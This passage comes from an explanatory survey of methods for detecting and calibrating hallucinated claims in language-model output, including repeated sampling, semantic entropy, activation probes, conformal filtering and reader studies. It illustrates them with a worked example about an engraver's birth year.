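CURE therefore seems better at reducing the number of false sentences a model writes than at identifying which of the remaining biographical ones are false. No results are available for a model as large as the leading chatbots.

### Asking the same question again

A model that has learned Haverbeke's birth year should keep giving it, while one that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turns this difference into a test that needs only the model's text. The method generates a passage, then 20 more from the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the original against the new passages.

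Suppose the original sentence is "Haverbeke was born in 1634", and five new answers to the same question are:

- "1634."
- "He was born in 1634."
- "Haverbeke's year of birth was 1634."
- "He was born in 1643."
- "He was born in 1641."

In one version of SelfCheckGPT, a language model judges whether each new answer supports the original sentence. Support counts as 0 and lack of support as 1, and the score is the average, so a higher score means the sentence is more suspect. If two of five new answers don't support the sentence, its score is 0.4.

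Farquhar and colleagues' measure, semantic entropy, looks at how widely the meanings scatter. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The first three answers form one group, and the other two form groups of their own, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.95

The entropy would be zero if all five answers meant the same thing, and at its maximum of 1.61 (ln 5) if they all meant different things. No two of the answers use the same words, so grouping them by wording instead of meaning would give 1.61, even though three of them agree. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting hallucinations, divides the entropy by its maximum so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, which gives 0.59 here. Neither the entropy nor the scaled value is the probability that the sentence is false.

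The two methods also measure slightly different things. If the original sentence had said 1643, only one of the five new answers would support it, and SelfCheckGPT's score would rise to 0.8. The semantic entropy would still be 0.95, because it measures how much the new answers about Haverbeke's birth year differ from one another. It therefore can't help a reader choose between 1634 and 1643.

Entropy adapted to single claims can make a poorly supported claim look reliable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) groups new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and treats higher entropy as a sign of hallucination. In the example, three answers support 1634 and two contradict it, so its entropy is 0.67. One answer supports 1643 and four contradict it, so its entropy is 0.50, and it looks safer than 1634 despite having less support. If every new answer contradicted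 a claim, its entropy would be zero, the same as if they had all supported it.

Grouping also takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 twice and as just 1998 once. The program put the full date and the year in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful. The same could happen if a model wrote "1634" in one session and "March 1634" in another.

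Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style articles by GPT-3. Only 27% of the sentences were fully accurate. They ranked the sentences from most to least likely to be accurate and measured the share that were accurate above each possible cut-off. Averaged over the cut-offs, this share was about 67% when SelfCheckGPT ranked the sentences, 54% when they were ranked by GPT-3's own word probabilities, and 27% in random order. SelfCheckGPT's figure rose only to 73% when it compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of new passages from GPT-3. Checking against GPT-3's own passages therefore worked nearly as well as checking against a small amount of independent evidence, though a single paragraph can't confirm much of a whole article.

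Semantic entropy ranked 79% of pairs correctly on Farquhar and colleagues' 30 combinations, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. They also tested semantic entropy on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. Measuring the semantic entropy of the answers worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

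Farquhar and colleagues try to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model could just as easily have written something else. They say their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. This limitation can matter a great deal in a newer model too, since gpt-4.1 was often wrong in Ding's tests even when most of its answers agreed. But Ding's questions had four options, which makes accidental agreement more likely than it would be for a question about a birth year.

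### Reading a model's internal activations

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. If these numbers differ between true and false sentences, a program might learn to tell the two apart without asking the model anything.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict whether a statement is true from a language model's activations for that statement. They trained it on statements already labelled true or false. The method requires access to the activations and a supply of checked statements. Users of a commercial chatbot normally have neither, but the company running it could use such a classifier and display the result.

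In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that classifiers of this kind failed on simple changes to the statements, such as adding "not". A classifier trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" may learn only that Paris and France go together, and would then label "Paris is not in France" true. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a classifier can learn some other property that coincides with truth in its training examples, such as being widely believed. That would hardly matter for well-known facts, but the classifier would label a popular misconception true.

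Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize three assumptions behind most of these classifiers.

One assumption is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single scale, so whatever isn't true must be false. This leaves out statements about which the model has learned nothing. If an engraver never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for either "born in 1634" or "not born in 1634".

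Another assumption is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau. A classifier trained to label the statement false then learns what the researchers know, which may not be in the model.

The remaining assumption is that the final word or full stop carries all the relevant information. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the claim isn't true or false until the word "Latvia", and the model may not carry the relevant information forward to the full stop.

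Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method combines the outputs of three classifiers, for true, false and neither. It processes every word in the sentence, but searches for the signal only in the part that completes the claim, and learns which words there carry it. They tested it on 16 open models with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" category, they wrote statements about invented things that no model could have read about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

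The older classifiers often called such statements true or false with high confidence, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to decline. The three-way method did better, including on subjects it had not been trained on. In the activations, "true" and "false" did not point in opposite directions. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along the "true" direction, the probability of the correct next words changed more than the probability of random words did. This suggests that the direction affects what the model writes.

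For a sentence about an obscure engraver, a reliable "neither" would be very useful, because it would mean that the year is a guess. But the made-up names may have made this category too easy. "Staakess" looks odd, and a classifier might learn to spot odd names. A real engraver's name usually looks ordinary, and a model may know that he existed without having learned when he was born. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that more checking is needed on whether their invented statements can stand in for real gaps in knowledge. The largest model they tested had about 14 billion parameters, and they used only simple English statements.

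### Falsehoods that a model has learned

Suppose Haverbeke was born in 1634, but a dictionary misprinted the year as 1643, later books copied the error, and the model learned it from them. The model will probably write 1643 every time. If somebody asks how sure it is, it may well give a high number. Its activations may look just as they do for a true statement. A perfect version of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's classifier would label 1643 true, because the classifier is meant to detect what the model has learned.

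Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how the different methods cope with such errors. They collected wrong answers from four open models on two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia, and asked each question 15 more times. They then compared the wrong answers that came back every time with those that varied. The table gives the share of right–wrong pairs that each method ranked correctly:

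| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Classifier on activations | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| The same, with a second model's activations added | 89–95% | 79–88% |

(The classifiers in the table trained on one set of questions and were then scored on the other.)

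Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. If a wrong answer never varies, its entropy is zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because the selection did not guarantee that those methods would fail. They all did worse on repeated errors, but the classifiers still did clearly better than chance. A repeated falsehood may therefore be represented slightly differently from a learned fact, at least in these older, fairly small models.

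Adding a second model helped because the two had often learned different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time, a larger model from another company made that error on only 9.6% of those questions. This evidence comes from outside the model that wrote the sentence, so it is partly independent.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. An invented example shows what this does to the value of asking again. Two models each answer 100 questions about birth years, and somebody asks each question several more times:

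| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, same answer every time | 54 | 72 |
| Right, answers vary | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong, same answer every time | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, answers vary | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of being right before asking again | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of being right if the answers all agree | 84% | 88% |

Agreement raises the reader's estimate by 24 points for the smaller model but only eight for the larger one. The larger model is more reliable, but repetition can reveal a smaller share of its errors.

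The example also shows how a signal can change a probability without being independent evidence. The smaller model's answers all agree in 54 of the 60 cases where it is right (90%) and in 10 of the 40 where it is wrong (25%), so agreement is 3.6 times as common when the answer is right. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the odds that the answer is right from 1.5:1 to 5.4:1, which is the 84% in the table.

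That calculation doesn't require a second source. A witness's hesitation before naming a year adds no new facts about Haverbeke, but a listener who knows that this witness hesitates mostly when guessing should trust the year less. In the same way, a model's repeated answers and stated confidence are evidence of how reliable it is on this question. If the model gives the same birth year every time, the reader can use its average accuracy on birth years it answers consistently instead of its average accuracy on all birth years.

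They also have a limit. Asking the smaller model a thousand more times would leave the estimate at 84%, because it would keep repeating the same ten errors. Asking for its confidence might not help either. If the model gives 95% to all 54 of the steady right answers and all ten of the steady wrong ones, that figure adds nothing once the reader has seen the answers agree. Multiplying the odds by a separate factor for each signal would count the same information twice. A reader who needs 95% before having 1634 carved on a gravestone can't get there by questioning this model further. Even the 84% estimate requires knowing how often the model's right and wrong answers repeat, which its replies about Haverbeke don't show.

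## What calibration information a reader would need

A model's stated confidence, or the agreement between its answers, is of little use to a reader until someone has checked how often claims with the same level of confidence or agreement are true. This checking is simple but tedious. Deciding what to report is harder, because figures that are accurate on average can still mislead a reader about an obscure subject, such as a little-known engraver.

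### Turning a score into a probability

Suppose a model attaches a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.95 to every claim it makes. A tester checks 1,000 of its claims about people, 500 at each confidence level, and finds that 450 of the 0.99 claims and 300 of the 0.95 claims are true. A reader who knows these results can treat 0.99 from this model as 90% and 0.95 as 60%, an adjustment statisticians call recalibration.

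The score doesn't have to look like a probability. Semantic entropy or the probability of the words would also do, provided that true and false claims tend to get different scores. If a model uses many different numbers, the tester can sort them into bands or fit a curve. One common curve, Platt scaling, works with log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds that the claim is true = a × (log-odds of the stated confidence) + b

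With a = 1.09 and b = −2.79, this turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.95 into 0.60. Temperature scaling uses only the multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.5, it turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.95 into 0.81, which corrects the first but leaves the second far too high.

As long as the multiplier is positive, neither method changes the order of the claims, so recalibration can correct the numbers but can't improve how well they rank true claims above false ones. A curve also tends to fit the claims used to draw it better than it fits new ones, so a careful tester checks it on a fresh sample.

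### Claims about famous and obscure people

The same 1,000 claims look less reassuring once the tester records whether each one is about a famous person or an obscure one:

| Recalibrated score | Person | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Famous | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 0.9 | Obscure | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.6 | Famous | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.6 | Obscure | 300 | 150 | 50% |

Overall, the recalibrated scores exactly match how often the claims are true. Of the 500 claims scored 0.9, 450 are true, and of the 500 scored 0.6, 300 are true. But the scores are too low for every claim about a famous person and too high for every claim about an obscure one. If the Haverbeke sentence has a score of 0.9, a reader who knows the whole table should put its chance of being true at 70%.

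The errors cancel only because of the mix of people in the sample. The scores aren't calibrated for a cataloguer who asks only about obscure engravers, because claims about them scored 0.9 are true 70% of the time and those scored 0.6 are true half the time.

The remedy is to calibrate within groups, so that the scores match the outcomes for famous people and for obscure people separately. A tester can do this by recalibrating the scores for each group on its own, though the figures for smaller groups are less certain.

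This also happens with real data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) grouped claims by their subjects' popularity and nationality, and argues that standard recalibration controls the average error but overlooks such subgroups. Recalibration lowered the Brier score, but in one case it increased errors within subgroups by about a fifth.

### What the Brier score adds together

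The Brier score mixes several things that matter separately to a reader. To pull them apart, sort the claims into groups with the same score and find the share that is true in each group. If *A* is the share of all claims that are true, then:

Brier score = calibration error + A × (1 − A) − resolution

The calibration error is the average of (score − share true in the group)², counting each claim once. The middle term depends only on how often the model is right, so changing the scores does not affect it. Resolution is the average of (share true in the group − A)². It is large when some groups are nearly all true and others mostly false, and it is closely related to discrimination.

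In the example, *A* is 0.75, so the middle term is always 0.188. A tester could score the claims in four ways:

| Score given to each claim | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own 0.99 or 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.230 |
| 0.75 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Recalibrated 0.9 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.165 |
| Recalibrated separately for famous and obscure people | 0 | 0.035 | 0.153 |

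Anna's method gives every claim a probability of 0.75. It is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. A reader would still do better with it than by taking the model's own numbers literally, because those numbers are heavily inflated, although they do separate claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely. Recalibration corrects the inflation without losing that separation.

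The calibration error is zero in the last three rows, so a reader who looked only at that figure might conclude that the methods were equally good. A calibration chart for a whole model can mislead in the same way.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete the lowest-scoring claims in an answer rather than giving each claim a probability. They stop when the chance that any error remains falls below a level chosen in advance. They call the result conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to the output of any predictor.

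A tester splits each answer in a set into claims, scores every claim and labels it true or false. The tester then records each answer's safe cut-off, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Deleting every claim with that score or less would leave only true ones. An answer with no false claims has a safe cut-off of zero.

Suppose the tester has labelled nine answers, and their safe cut-offs, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. If at least 80% of answers should contain no errors, the tester adds one to the number of labelled answers, multiplies by 0.8, rounds up if necessary, and takes the cut-off in that position. The result is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth cut-off is 0.70. A program then deletes every claim in later answers that scores 0.70 or less.

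A new answer might include the claims that Haverbeke was an engraver (0.95), worked in Antwerp (0.75) and was born in 1634 (0.40). The program would delete the birth year and keep the rest.

To see why this works, put the new answer together with the nine labelled ones. If nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, its own safe cut-off, which nobody knows, is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions. The chance that it falls in one of the lowest eight is 80%, and in that case deleting everything up to 0.70 removes all its false claims. In general, if α is the share of answers allowed to contain an error:

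P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good the scores are. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the program would have to delete far more. The number of labelled answers limits how strong the guarantee can be. Nine answers can support a guarantee of at most 90%, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 answers.

The proof requires the labelled answers and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new answer in advance. This condition fails if the tester labels answers about film stars and the reader asks about engravers.

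Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in paid crowd workers' labels. Their best scores came from generating five more answers and counting how many contained the claim, much as SelfCheckGPT does. Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies that were free of errors from about a quarter to about 80%, and kept around half the claims. In one biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, filtering removed his date and place of birth but kept his profession and newspaper.

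Under the theory, a program could also replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one instead of deleting it, for example by changing "born in 1634" to "born in the 1630s". A reader who only wants to know when Haverbeke was active would find that more useful than a gap.

### Why 80% is not a promise about one sentence

The guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 90% of the questions people ask are about famous subjects, and 85% of the filtered answers to them are free of errors. The other 10% are about obscure subjects, where only 35% of the filtered answers are free of errors. The overall figure is 80% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35%), so an 80% guarantee holds, but it would mislead someone reading about an obscure engraver. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, make the same criticism of methods that use one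 threshold for every question, which can be too lenient on hard questions and too strict on easy ones.

The method's 80% target also applies to whole answers, including empty ones. An answer with no claims left counts as error-free. If the program deletes every claim in 40 of 100 answers, and 20 of the remaining 60 contain an error, the method has met its target. But only 67% of the answers that still have text are error-free.

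The figure can also be too pessimistic for a single claim. Suppose each of 100 answers has five claims left, and 20 of the answers contain exactly one false claim. Then 480 of the 500 claims are true, or 96%. If every claim in those 20 answers were false, the share would be 80%. The guarantee doesn't distinguish between these cases, or between a claim that scored 0.71, just above the threshold, and one that scored 0.99.

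Finally, it is an average over the samples a tester might have labelled, so a threshold set on one particular sample can do worse than the average. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into two halves, setting the threshold on one and measuring errors on the other. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the splits. Some of that variation comes from measuring on only 25 answers, and all of it should shrink with more labels.

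### Guarantees for groups of questions

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses the uneven guarantee by letting the threshold depend on the question. The method can guarantee the chosen level within each group, such as a medical topic or a level of fame, if the tester names the groups beforehand.

Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and grouped them by how many views each page received in January 2023. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. Their method kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, so the error rate stayed on target in every group. However, the claim scores were so weakly related to truth that they set a loose standard, allowing up to three false claims in each biography.

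Cherian and colleagues cite proofs that the groups cannot be shrunk to a single question each without strong assumptions about the data, unless the output becomes too vague to be useful. These proofs help clarify the claim that nobody can assign a probability to a single sentence. They rule out a guarantee that holds for every individual question whatever the data are like, but they allow a guarantee for a group, such as questions about obscure engravers, or a Bayesian estimate based on stated assumptions.

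High guarantees also require deleting many claims. On medical questions, a 90% guarantee left an average of 24% of the claims when the scores came from counting repeated answers, and 39% with a better combination of scores. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) still describes existing methods as deleting too many true claims to be practical, and reports that scores learned for the purpose keep up to 141% more.

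Cherian and colleagues' other remedy is to fix roughly how much text to keep and let the guarantee vary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the entire answer. Lowering the guarantee to 63% preserved nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured shares well.

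This is closer to what a reader needs, because an answer labeled "63%" is more informative than one whose hard parts a program has silently removed. But the 63% depends on how the researchers decided what was true. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each claim with a reference answer, and for many questions a language model had written the reference answer too. The figure is the probability that one model finds every claim supported by a text that another model may have written, which isn't quite the probability that the claims are true.

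### When the model or the questions change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They set a threshold on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and applied it to claims by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest in mathematics. This did not happen when the threshold was set on Qwen's own claims. Some scoring methods still met the target with the GPT-4 threshold, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they didn't work equally well with other models.

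Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers fell further as they replaced more claims. Putting enough false claims into the labelled sample as well brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty. The models in these tests had reference texts to work from, such as the Wikipedia page of the person in question, and in most of the tests the scoring programs had them too. A reader with no independent evidence has little reason to expect more reliable results.

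Changing the model is an obvious risk, but *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) changed only how the same model ran. The paper tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, using a version of conformal prediction that returns a set of options guaranteed to contain the right one 90% of the time. It varied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how sharply the model favours its most probable options.

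One demonstration used models run at a temperature of 0.5 with heavy quantization. When the threshold came from the same settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When it came from other settings, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule is to keep every option with at least 0.15, so all three stay. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The third option drops out, and if it was the right answer, the set no longer contains it.

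The effect varied a lot between models and question sets, and in some cases the answer sets became too cautious instead. So a reader can't correct for a change of settings by subtracting a standard amount. A company could set a separate threshold for every combination of settings it uses and apply the strictest one, which would keep the guarantee but return larger answer sets. These results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, so the drop may be larger or smaller when a program filters free text. The cause would be the same, though, because any score that depends on the model's probabilities changes with the settings.

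### A test of calibration claim by claim

Filtering doesn't give the reader a number for how likely each surviving claim is to be true. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to supply one in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, for users who must decide whether to accept a claim, reject it or look it up.

Their method needs only the model's text. A program splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words and gives each a score:

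score = w × (share of repeated answers that contain the claim) + (1 − w) × (the model's confidence when asked to check it)

The score is 0.65 if three of five repeated answers contain the claim that Haverbeke was born in 1634, the model's stated confidence is 0.7, and w is 0.5. The researchers choose w separately for each model using labelled data, then recalibrate the scores with Platt or temperature scaling. For open models, they use the average probability of the words instead of the stated confidence.

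They measure success mainly with the expected calibration error, which sorts the scores into ten bands and averages the gap between each band's mean score and the share of that band that is right. For the model that used only 0.99 and 0.95, this error would be 0.22 before recalibration and zero afterwards, and for Anna it would also be zero.

The new method's best result was for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, where its expected calibration error was 0.006, compared with 0.090 for the average probability of the words in the answer. But its AUROC was worse (0.62 compared with 0.77), and so was its Brier score (0.21 compared with 0.16). Its scores matched the average outcome more closely but were less useful for deciding which answers to accept. The chosen w was 1, so the score came entirely from counting repeated answers. The calibration error on the data used to choose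 w was 0.022, which suggests that the 0.006 was partly luck.

Abbasli and colleagues' results contradict their claim that their method had a lower calibration error than uncalibrated word probabilities for every model on TriviaQA. The error rose from 0.046 to 0.200 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.044 to 0.123 for Mistral 7B, and they give no result for their method with GPT-4. They also report a calibration error of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.31 for a rival method, which looks wrong because scores that well calibrated should rarely have a Brier score much above 0.25.

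On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the method's calibration error with GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling alone. Abbasli and colleagues explain that GPT-4o's false claims were fluent and confident, and that their method's estimates reflected this confidence. A method that cross-examined the model for contradictions had an error of 0.112. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need an outside source or some other active check.

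Giving each claim its own number is still a good idea. But this test doesn't establish that the numbers are ready for readers to use, particularly as it covers trivia and misconceptions and includes none of the current leading models.

### What to publish with a sentence

A sentence with enough information attached would let a reader skip most of this. For the claim about Haverbeke, using the invented figures for famous and obscure people, the information might look like this:

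| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence in this claim | 70% that he was born in 1634 |
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, quantization, no web search |
| Kind of question | Claims about obscure people to which the model gave 0.99 |
| Labelled sample | 100 claims, of which 70 were true, checked in September 2026 |
| Who measured it | A university library, using parish registers and printed dictionaries |

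A reader needs a confidence score for the individual claim rather than the whole answer, and that score should be recalibrated. If a company published only the model's own score of 0.99, a reader could not tell that only 70% of claims with that score were true.

A reader would need the exact model version because a threshold set for one model can fail on another. Doula and Mühlhäuser's results are a good reason to list the quantization and temperature too, and they recommend that researchers report these settings as routinely as the model and the test questions. A chatbot's users normally can't see either setting, so only the company that runs it could supply them.

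A reader needs to know what kind of question the 70% comes from, because they might otherwise take it for an average over film stars and presidents. If they know it comes from questions about obscure people, they can argue that birth years are harder than other facts about such people and lower the estimate.

The sample size needed depends on what the reader wants to do. With 100 claims, a measured accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about nine percentage points, and narrowing that to two points would take about 2,000 claims. Suppose a reader wants the model to be more than 95% accurate before paying for a gravestone. To be reasonably sure of that, a tester would have to check at least 59 claims of the relevant kind and find no errors, because a model that is right exactly 95% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right. The sample must also have gone through the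 same filter as the sentence, because claims that survive a filter are usually more reliable than the rest.

The date of a calibration test matters even when a model keeps its name, since developers alter models without renaming them. Cherian and colleagues warn that new questions may also not be comparable with the old ones if people start to use a system differently.

The reader should know who labelled the claims and how, because labels can be wrong. If 30 of 100 claims are false and the checker misses ten of them, the published share of true claims will be 80% instead of 70%. A developer has an interest in a high figure, and a checker who relies on the same faulty source as the model will confirm the model's mistakes. Hand labelling by specialists is slow, so large samples usually depend on automatic checking, as Cherian and colleagues' biographies did. A sensible compromise would be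 to label a large sample automatically, have people check part of it and publish how often they disagreed with the automatic labels.

Some evaluators already publish part of this information. Artificial Analysis names each model and its reasoning setting, describes its questions and marks the answers by its own procedure, so the figures don't come from the developers. But its results are averages over many questions and don't give a confidence for a particular claim. ffrench-Constant and colleagues publish how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but only on multiple-choice questions. Among developers, OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 in 2023, also only for multiple-choice questions.

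Sánchez's results come closest to a table that a reader could use, because they give the share of right answers at each level of stated confidence for each model, along with the number of answers. But the models were given the documents they needed. To apply the figures to Haverbeke's birth year, a reader would have to assume that a model's stated confidence is as reliable when it recalls facts about the seventeenth century as when it answers from a folder of accounts.

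## How readers respond to generated text and to stated uncertainty

A published figure of 70% for Haverbeke's birth year is useful only if readers take it to mean a 70% chance that the year is correct. Most generated sentences come without a figure, so readers have to judge them by the text alone. Researchers have tested how well people judge sentences with and without such a figure.

### Telling true from false by reading

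In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). The question was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. In the wrong answers, the chatbot told the user to water the plant every day, multiply force by mass instead of dividing, or start the drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

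Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the conversation before rating its accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a right answer would be rated higher than a wrong one in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Because the researchers made up the conversations, the result doesn't depend on an outdated model, but it also doesn't show how readers handle the mistakes that models actually make.

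In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% were at least moderately confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by their poor quality. Relying on poor quality would catch only the clumsy hallucinations. One participant who was unsure said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

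Readers who miss an error don't seem to detect it unconsciously. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read generated text. Their brains responded differently to hallucinated words than to other words only when they recognized the hallucination.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) points out that spotting generated text is a separate skill from spotting false text, but people do badly at both. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants judged news items written by people and by models, and their guesses about the source were nearly the same for both kinds. Someone who finds the Haverbeke sentence on an unsigned web page may therefore not know whether to apply a person's error rate or a model's.

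### A model's confidence and its readers' confidence

A model's internal probabilities often separate right answers from wrong ones better than its readers can. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its answer. For the trivia questions, it came from Kadavath and colleagues' method of asking the model whether its own answer was true. Each model also wrote an explanation of its answer.

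In the first experiment, 122 people read 40 questions each, along with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence. The table compares their estimates with the model's own, and also includes a second experiment with different wording:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly** | | | |
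| Model's confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

With ordinary explanations, readers ranked answers only slightly better than chance and generally thought the models more accurate than they were. Part of that overestimate could come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% on a large sample of trivia to 63% on the questions readers saw. Readers couldn't have known about this selection. But it barely changed PaLM 2's accuracy (51% before and 50% after), and PaLM 2's readers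 had the largest calibration error.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than others. For GPT-3.5, they ranked 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 58% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, another 179 people read answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers then gave a long explanation, some a short one, and some none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths of these answers were 115, 34 and nine words, respectively.

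Longer explanations made readers more confident but no more accurate. They ranked 54% of pairs correctly with long explanations and 57% with none. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the opening phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" was as likely to introduce a low-confidence answer as a high-confidence one.

To estimate the effect of phrases that matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only those of these estimates where the phrase already did. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" if the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. This closed between about a third and two thirds of the gap in ranking and reduced the readers' calibration error for every model. For GPT-4o mini, the readers were then better calibrated than the model.

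These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, readers ranked 69% of pairs correctly with the chosen cut-offs, but the average across all the cut-offs tried was 65%, which is still better than 59%. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Readers might rely on the phrases more if they learned that the wording reflected the chatbot's confidence.

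Participants' better estimates did not make their answers more accurate. On the exam questions, they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help them answer correctly, because people can recognize a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

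Someone reading about Haverbeke has an easier decision, since they can refuse to rely on 1634 without proposing another year. Iizuka's formula gives an idea of how much better judgment would help them. If a model is right 60% of the time, raising the share of its claims that readers judge correctly from 59% to 69% raises the share of accepted claims that are true from 68% to 77%. The experiment didn't test this kind of decision, so the improvement is only inferred from the rankings.

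### Hedges, highlights and percentages

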